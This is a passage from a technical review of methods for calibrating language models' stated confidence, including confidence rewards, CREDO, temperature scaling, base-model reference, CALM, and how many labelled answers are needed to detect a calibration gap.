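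Finlay and colleagues suggest that estimating success before reasoning teaches the model to detect signs of difficulty in the question itself. The swapped experiment supports their choice of targets but doesn't test this explanation directly. The smaller model's estimate changed only a little after it read its own solution. On the unseen datasets, the estimate rose by 5 points on average after a right answer and fell by 3.6 after a wrong one.

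### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives one reward for the whole response, so the same reward trains the model both to answer correctly and to judge its answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that these aims conflict in an overconfident model. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, a training step that makes right answers more likely also raises average confidence, even though it needs to fall. Its proposed method, DCPO, rewards the answer tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration.

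In the DCPO paper's mathematics tests, DCPO lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, while RLCR was less accurate. But the conflict doesn't always reduce accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RLCR was slightly more accurate than ordinary RL on mathematics.

Later tests of DCPO on other task families have given conflicting results. Wang and colleagues trained with DCPO on mathematics and found an ECE of 0.32 on their unseen datasets, much better than the 0.52 for ordinary RL. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* also trained with it on mathematics but tested on programming, where the ECE was 0.33, no better than the 0.32 for ordinary GRPO.

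The form of the reward may be part of the problem. DCPO penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target that combines whether the answer was right with the group's success rate. Suppose the model solves a question 70% of the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Stating 0.85 every time gives the smallest average distance, so the best policy under this reward is overconfident. The average squared distance would be smallest at 0.7, the model's actual success rate.

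### Reading the confidence instead of sampling a number

CREDO, the method proposed in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoids the problem of rarely stated values by not having the model write a number. At a fixed place after the answer, it compares the probabilities of two reserved tokens, $H$ for high and $L$ for low:

$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H) + \pi(L)}.$$

Training can then minimise $(c - t)^2$ directly, where $t$ is again a mix of the answer's outcome and the group's success rate. With a sampled number, the model has to try a value to learn its reward. Here every response shows whether $c$ is too high or too low, and by how much. The correction to the difference between the two tokens' scores is proportional to

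$$2(c - t)\,c(1 - c).$$

For a target of 0.5, this is 0.043 when $c = 0.95$ and 0.010 when $c = 0.99$. Training therefore still corrects extreme confidence slowly, but the correction no longer depends on the model producing a different value by chance.

CREDO's mixed target is less noisy, but the paper shows that it also loses some information about the individual answer. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right on a question that the model solves half the time, the best value of $c$ with eight attempts and equal weights is 0.725 instead of 0.9.

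The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or programming and tested it on both. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over three training runs for the trained models.

| | Trained and tested on mathematics | Trained on mathematics, tested on programming | Trained and tested on programming | Trained on programming, tested on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
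| GRPO | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| RLCR | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DCPO | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| CREDO | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

CREDO had the lowest ECE in every column. On mathematics, a model trained on programming was about as well calibrated as one trained on mathematics (0.12 against 0.10, a difference within the variation between runs). Calibration transferred less completely from mathematics to programming, where ECE was 0.14, compared with 0.06 after training on programming.

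These two families are similar in that both require step-by-step reasoning and have answers that a program can check. *Confidence is Not Universal* gives reason to expect transfer between them, so CREDO's results don't test the harder move from reasoning to factual questions.

Some of CREDO's advantage in ranking comes from reading probabilities instead of written numbers. After training on programming, CREDO had an AUROC of 0.86 on mathematics, compared with 0.73 for GRPO's stated confidence. But using an average calculated from the probabilities GRPO gave to each digit raised its AUROC to 0.83 without further training, though its ECE remained high, at 0.31. The GRPO model already had much of the information needed to rank its answers, but it needed training to bring its confidence in line with its accuracy.

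### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent's confidence has to predict how a whole series of actions will end. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state, at every step, its chance of completing the task. The reward for each step was based on the Brier score, which compared the stated chance with the task's final success or failure.

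On ALFWorld's household chores, the agent's ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. It completed about a fifth of the tasks both before and after training. However, only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of $0.057 \times 0.943 = 0.054$. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning that success is rare, as Hathidara also points out.

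AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, which shows that the agents learned something more. An agent can improve its AUROC by recognising which tasks are too hard for it, or by noticing that its current attempt is going badly.

To test whether the agent could recognise failed attempts and not just hard tasks, Hathidara had it attempt each task several times and compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC for these comparisons was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, so training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one. On the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, its AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, because it had learned to recognise hard tasks sooner.

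In TextWorld, a set of text games, training did improve how well the agent's confidence separated successful from failed attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose by 0.07. Hathidara calls this transfer to a second environment, but the agent was trained again in TextWorld. The result therefore shows that the training method also works there, but not that confidence learned in one environment carries over to another. Each version of the online training also used only one random seed.

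An earlier part of the study, based on recorded attempts, shows that a simple cue can easily be mistaken for self-knowledge. Training raised AUROC in ALFWorld from 0.52 to 0.68, but a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79. Long attempts fail more often. An agent that learned this cue could report misleading confidence in an environment where successful attempts also take many steps.

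### Which part of the improvement survives?

The next table compares gains over the starting model on trained and unseen families. CALIBER's figures for unseen families are averages over GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For CREDO, the starting model's confidence is taken from its digit probabilities, so that confidence is based on probabilities for both the starting model and the trained one.

| Method and training data | Fall in ECE: trained | Unseen | Rise in AUROC: trained | Unseen |
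|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, mathematics | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CalibSFT then RLCR, mathematics | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| CALIBER, 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| CALIBER, 30 billion parameters, mathematics | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| CREDO, programming | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

At least 80% of the fall in ECE carried over to unseen families, and in three rows ECE fell more there than on the training families. In those rows, the starting model was much more overconfident on the unseen datasets, so lowering its confidence could reduce ECE more. The gain in ranking carried over less reliably. Three of the five models kept between a quarter and two fifths of it, while the larger CALIBER model kept about four fifths. CREDO kept all of it, but only between programming and mathematics.

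This is consistent with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that ranking partly survived and calibration didn't, because they measured how good the confidence was on new tasks, not how much it had improved. By that standard, calibration is still worse on unseen families in the newer experiments. ECE there was between 0.12 and 0.18 for the last four methods in the table. That was about twice the value on the trained family for two of them and more than five times for the CALIBER models. With RLCR alone, ECE on unseen families was 0.31.

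The two kinds of gain are useful for different things. A model can lower its ECE by reporting lower confidence across a whole group of difficult questions, as the smaller CALIBER model did with graduate-level science. This can warn a user to check every answer in that group, but it doesn't help someone who has time to check only ten answers out of a hundred and needs to know which ten are most likely to be wrong.

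## Can confidence be corrected for a new task with few or no labels?

Training a model to report its confidence requires many answers marked right or wrong, and it changes the model. It takes less work to leave the model as it is and adjust its confidence afterwards. A developer can fit the adjustment on an old task, take it from the base model, or fit it on a few marked answers from the new task. Only the marked answers from the new task give direct evidence of how often the model is right on that task.

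### Temperature scaling on a harder task

If option $i$ has the score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, temperature scaling changes the option's probability to

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled examples. Dividing every score by $T$ leaves the highest score highest, so the answers and accuracy stay the same.

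Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. The chosen option scores 4 higher than the other in half of its answers and 2 higher in the rest. If this lead is $d$, the model's confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$. Fitting the temperature $T$ on the first task gives about 2. On a harder task, the leads are the same, but accuracy is 18 percentage points lower in both groups.

| Lead | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ | Accuracy, first task | Accuracy, harder task |
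|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% | 55% |

On the first task, the temperature cuts expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.13 to almost zero. On the harder task, it cuts ECE from 0.31 to 0.18, and the remaining 0.18 equals the drop in accuracy. Refitting the temperature on labelled answers from the harder task raises it to about 5.3 and cuts ECE to 0.03. Some error remains because the two groups now need different temperatures, 4.7 and 10.

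### When a borrowed correction helps

In this example, the old temperature is wrong for the new task but still better than no correction, because the model is overconfident on both tasks. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrating Zero-shot Cross-lingual (Un-)structured Predictions*, found a similar benefit in real models. They fine-tuned multilingual models on six tasks in English, including part-of-speech tagging and deciding whether one sentence implies another, and tested them in seven other languages. Calibration was worse in the other languages, especially those least like English. A temperature fitted only on English examples still lowered ECE, even in the languages least like English.

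The task stayed the same while the language changed, so this is the second step of the ladder and not a new task family. Temperature scaling also worked poorly for predictions made of several parts. To find a name such as "Bank of England" in a text, the model has to make a decision about each word, and its confidence in the whole name combines its confidence in those decisions. Jiang and colleagues got better results on such predictions with a Gaussian process, which adjusts the scores with a flexible curve instead of a single number.

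In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) used general instruction data where they had no data from the task. They wanted to stop models from choosing unlikely words while reasoning. On labelled text, they measured how often the model's first, second or third choice for the next token was right at each level of confidence. For example, when one small Qwen model gave its first choice a probability above 80%, that choice was right 91% of the time and the second choice 4%. Their method then lets the model sample only from choices that are right often enough.

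Big-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, has no training examples, so Li and colleagues took these measurements from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a majority vote over 32 attempts, accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 16.2% when the model could sample any token. But excluding every token with a probability below 5%, which needs no calibration data, gave 31.6%. The general data was therefore usable, but it added only 0.4 percentage points over the fixed cutoff. The method also corrects the choice of tokens, so it may not correct the model's confidence in a finished answer.

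### Using the base model as a reference

The base model may be a better source of confidence than an old task. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, started from the observation that fine-tuned models are often overconfident while their base models are fairly well calibrated. In their simplest method, the fine-tuned model writes an answer and the base model then reads the question and the answer. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's $L$ tokens:

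$$c = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This needs no labels, but it requires running a second model on every answer. To avoid that, the researchers also trained a linear map that estimates the base model's last internal activations from the fine-tuned model's. They feed this estimate into the base model's output layer to get the probabilities. Training the map requires questions but not their correct answers.

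The table shows ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first four datasets ask for facts in free form, and MMLU is multiple choice.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Base model reads the answer | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Temperature fitted on labels from the same dataset | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

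The base model's confidence was better on every dataset. On TriviaQA and MMLU, it was nearly as good as confidence corrected with a temperature fitted on labels. But on Natural Questions and SQuAD it was still off by 25 to 30 points, and fitting a temperature on labels would have reduced that error to less than 10.

The method also worked on versions of OLMo-2-7B released after three successive stages of fine-tuning: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On TriviaQA, the ECE of the model's own probabilities rose from 0.16 to 0.20 and then to 0.21 over these stages, while the ECE with the linear map stayed between 0.03 and 0.06.

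Tan and colleagues then fitted each correction on one of the four free-form datasets and applied it to the others. The linear map worked as well on the other datasets as on the one used to fit it, but with temperature scaling, ECE was on average 0.089 higher on the other datasets. They attribute this to differences in accuracy, since a temperature fitted where the model is usually right leaves it overconfident where it is usually wrong. They conclude that temperature scaling is ineffective in such cases.

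The paper's figures suggest a milder conclusion. The temperature had an average ECE of 0.06 on the dataset it was fitted on, so its average on other datasets should be about 0.15. On the same four datasets, the linear map averaged 0.20 and the uncorrected model 0.38. The temperature's ECE rose much more than the linear map's on a new dataset, but was probably still lower on average. Its results are also less predictable, because they depend on how similar the model's accuracy is on the original and new datasets.

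All of these tests use factual or multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues did not test long answers or complex reasoning, and they leave open why base models stay better calibrated. A developer also needs the base model's parameters, which are unavailable when a company offers the model only through an interface.

### Training the model to be less certain in general

A third approach changes the model so that its confidence needs less correction on any particular task. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, propose a method called CALM, which places one optimisation problem inside another (bilevel optimisation). The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning on given answers, except that a set of adjustable numbers stretches and shifts the score of each token. The outer problem chooses those numbers so that the model's predictions on a separate set of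 inputs have the highest possible entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is high when probability is spread over many options. With four options, it is 0.17 if one has 97% of the probability and the others 1% each, 0.94 if one has 70% and the others 10% each, and 1.39 if all are equally likely. Computing $H$ requires no labels. On its own, the outer problem would make the model equally unsure about everything, but the inner problem prevents this because the model still has to fit the training answers. Solving both problems exactly would take too much computation for a large model, so CALM uses an approximation.

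The researchers trained four chat models with CALM on Alpaca and tested them on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

| | Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, no correction | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| ECE, temperature fitted on other data | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| ECE, CALM | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |
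| Accuracy, no correction | 66.8% | 44.7% | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy, CALM | 64.5% | 45.0% | 59.0% | 51.6% |

Here the borrowed temperature made two models better calibrated and two worse, and the average ECE stayed at 0.17. CALM lowered ECE for all four, to an average of 0.08. Mistral's ECE improved the most, but it also lost the most accuracy, 8 points. Llama's accuracy fell by 2 points on these questions and by an average of almost 6 on five other tests. Results for these two models also varied more from one training run to the next.

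CALM also needs some labels. Jin and colleagues chose its settings by finding the lowest ECE among versions that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy, and measuring ECE or accuracy requires answers marked right or wrong. The gain was smaller when they trained on one set of factual questions and tested on another. Average calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067, but OLMo's did not improve.

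The method also relies on the model being overconfident. Raising entropy lowers confidence whether or not the answers are right, so it would worsen the calibration of a model that is already underconfident, as Damani and colleagues' calibrated model was on common-sense questions.

### Why unlabelled questions can't reveal accuracy

A developer usually has plenty of unlabeled questions from a new task. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proves that estimating accuracy from the model's behavior on such questions is impossible in general without assumptions about how the new data differ from the old.

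Without labelled examples from a new task, a developer can't always tell how accurate a model is on it. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 contract clauses as enforceable or unenforceable, and 900 of its answers are right in one country. A second country has the opposite rule for every clause, so only 100 of the same answers are right there. The texts and the model's answers, confidence and internal activations are identical in both countries. Any accuracy estimate calculated from them alone would therefore be the same for both, even though the true accuracy is 90% in one and 10% in the other.

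An assumption about how the tasks differ can rule out such cases. If only the distribution of inputs changes (covariate shift), the developer can reweight graded answers from the old task to match the new one. But a new task family shares too few inputs with the old task for this to work.

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, makes a different assumption. On labelled data from the old task, it finds the threshold $t$ for which the share of answers with confidence below $t$ equals the error rate:

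$$P_{\text{old}}(c < t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}.$$

It then estimates accuracy on the new task as the share of answers there with confidence of at least $t$. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time on the old task and 80% of its answers there have confidence of at least 0.7, then $t$ is 0.7. If only 60% of its answers on the new task have confidence of at least 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 60%.

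The method doesn't need calibrated confidence, but the share of answers above the threshold has to fall in step with accuracy. In the researchers' experiments, the method estimated accuracy on shifted data two to four times more accurately than earlier methods. The estimate is least reliable for the models that most need it, those whose stated confidence stays the same on every task, like the one Damani and colleagues trained with ordinary RLVR. The share of their answers above the threshold wouldn't fall when their accuracy did.

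### What a few labels add

Even a few labelled answers can distinguish the two countries in the contract example. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) use the labelled examples that developers often put in a prompt to show a model the task. Before the model sees each example's label, the researchers record the model's prediction and confidence. The prompt then contains a short record of the model's recent successes and failures on the new task.

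A small network called CalibFormer reads this record and predicts whether the model's next answer will be right. At each position it sees five numbers:

- the probabilities of the model's two most likely labels
- whether its previous prediction was right
- the probability it gave to the previous example's true label
- the squared error of that probability

None of these depends on what the task is about. Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three language models and ten classification tasks, then tested it on other models and tasks, such as detecting toxic comments and deciding when to call a software tool. The table shows average ECE with randomly chosen examples in the prompt. They fitted temperatures in two ways, and the table shows the better result.

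| Model | No correction | Temperature fitted on the prompt's examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

CalibFormer had the lowest average for every model, but most of its gain comes from having labels at all. Plain temperature scaling fitted on the same examples achieved 90% of the improvement for Phi-4-mini and 55% for Qwen3.5-9B, with the other two models in between. Temperature scaling fails in many of the earlier experiments because its labels come from the wrong task.

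The calibrator itself can learn a shortcut. In one of the paper's variations, CalibFormer also received a numerical description of each input's content, and its average ECE on new tasks rose from 0.054 to 0.085. It had probably learned which topics were difficult in the training tasks, a pattern that didn't hold in other tasks.

The experiment used more labels than it appears to, because each test question came with its own examples from a large labelled collection. A developer with only ten labelled examples would have to use the same ten every time, and an unlucky set would distort the confidence of every answer. CalibFormer also handles only classification. In free-form writing, it is harder to list the possible answers or to judge whether each one is right.

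Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) show what more labels can do in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*. They fine-tuned several relatives of BERT to sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts, labelling each post by the forum it came from. They then tested the averaged predictions of three models on a separately collected set of Reddit posts about depression and suicidal thoughts.

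Fitting a temperature on 892 labelled posts from the new source cut ECE from 0.066 to 0.033 on 916 other posts, none by the same authors. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.03 on a test of this size, because accuracy within each bin varies by chance. The correction may therefore have worked about as well as the test could detect.

The averaged model was slightly underconfident on the original data and needed a temperature of 0.89, which raises confidence, but it was overconfident on the new posts and needed 1.5, which lowers it. Keeping the old temperature would have made the overconfidence worse, even though the website and the two labels were the same. Boulila and colleagues recommend refitting the temperature on a small labelled sample from each new source.

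### How many labels reveal a ten-point gap?

Before correcting anything, a developer may only want to know whether confidence is badly off. Let $g$ be the difference between mean confidence and accuracy on the new task. Each marked answer gives one measurement of it, the confidence minus the outcome, $c_i - z_i$. The variance of these measurements is

$$s^2 = \text{Brier} - g^2,$$

so the average over $n$ answers has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. A common standard is to test at the 5% level and to want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. This requires

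$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{g^2} \approx \frac{7.85\, s^2}{g^2}.$$

Suppose the model reports 80% confidence for every answer but is right only 70% of the time. Then $s^2$ is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ and $g$ is 0.1, so the developer needs about 165 marked answers. The next table shows how well other sample sizes work in the same case. The formula is only approximate for samples as small as 20.

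| Marked answers | Standard error, in points | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 16% |
| 50 | 6.5 | 34% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 59% |
| 165 | 3.6 | 80% |
| 892 | 1.5 | over 99% |

If accuracy is 50% and confidence is 60%, the number of answers needed rises to about 200. If confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, the Brier score is lower and fewer answers are needed. Halving the gap between confidence and accuracy to five points roughly quadruples the number.

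The table helps explain why a few examples in a prompt can help Phi-4-mini so much. Its ECE was 0.257 before correction, and an error that large is often visible in a small sample. An error of only a few points is hard to detect with the same number of examples. CalibFormer can supplement them with what it learned from other tasks, which may be why its relative improvement over plain temperature scaling was larger for Qwen3.5-9B, the best-calibrated of the four models before correction.

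A developer who finds no gap between average confidence and accuracy can't conclude that the model is calibrated, because this gap is only a lower bound on ECE. Checking for a ten-point gap in each of five confidence groups takes about 165 marked answers per group, or more than 800 in total. The marked answers should also come from a random sample of the new task's questions. If the developer marks only answers that users complained about, accuracy will look too low, and the correction will make the model underconfident on the rest.
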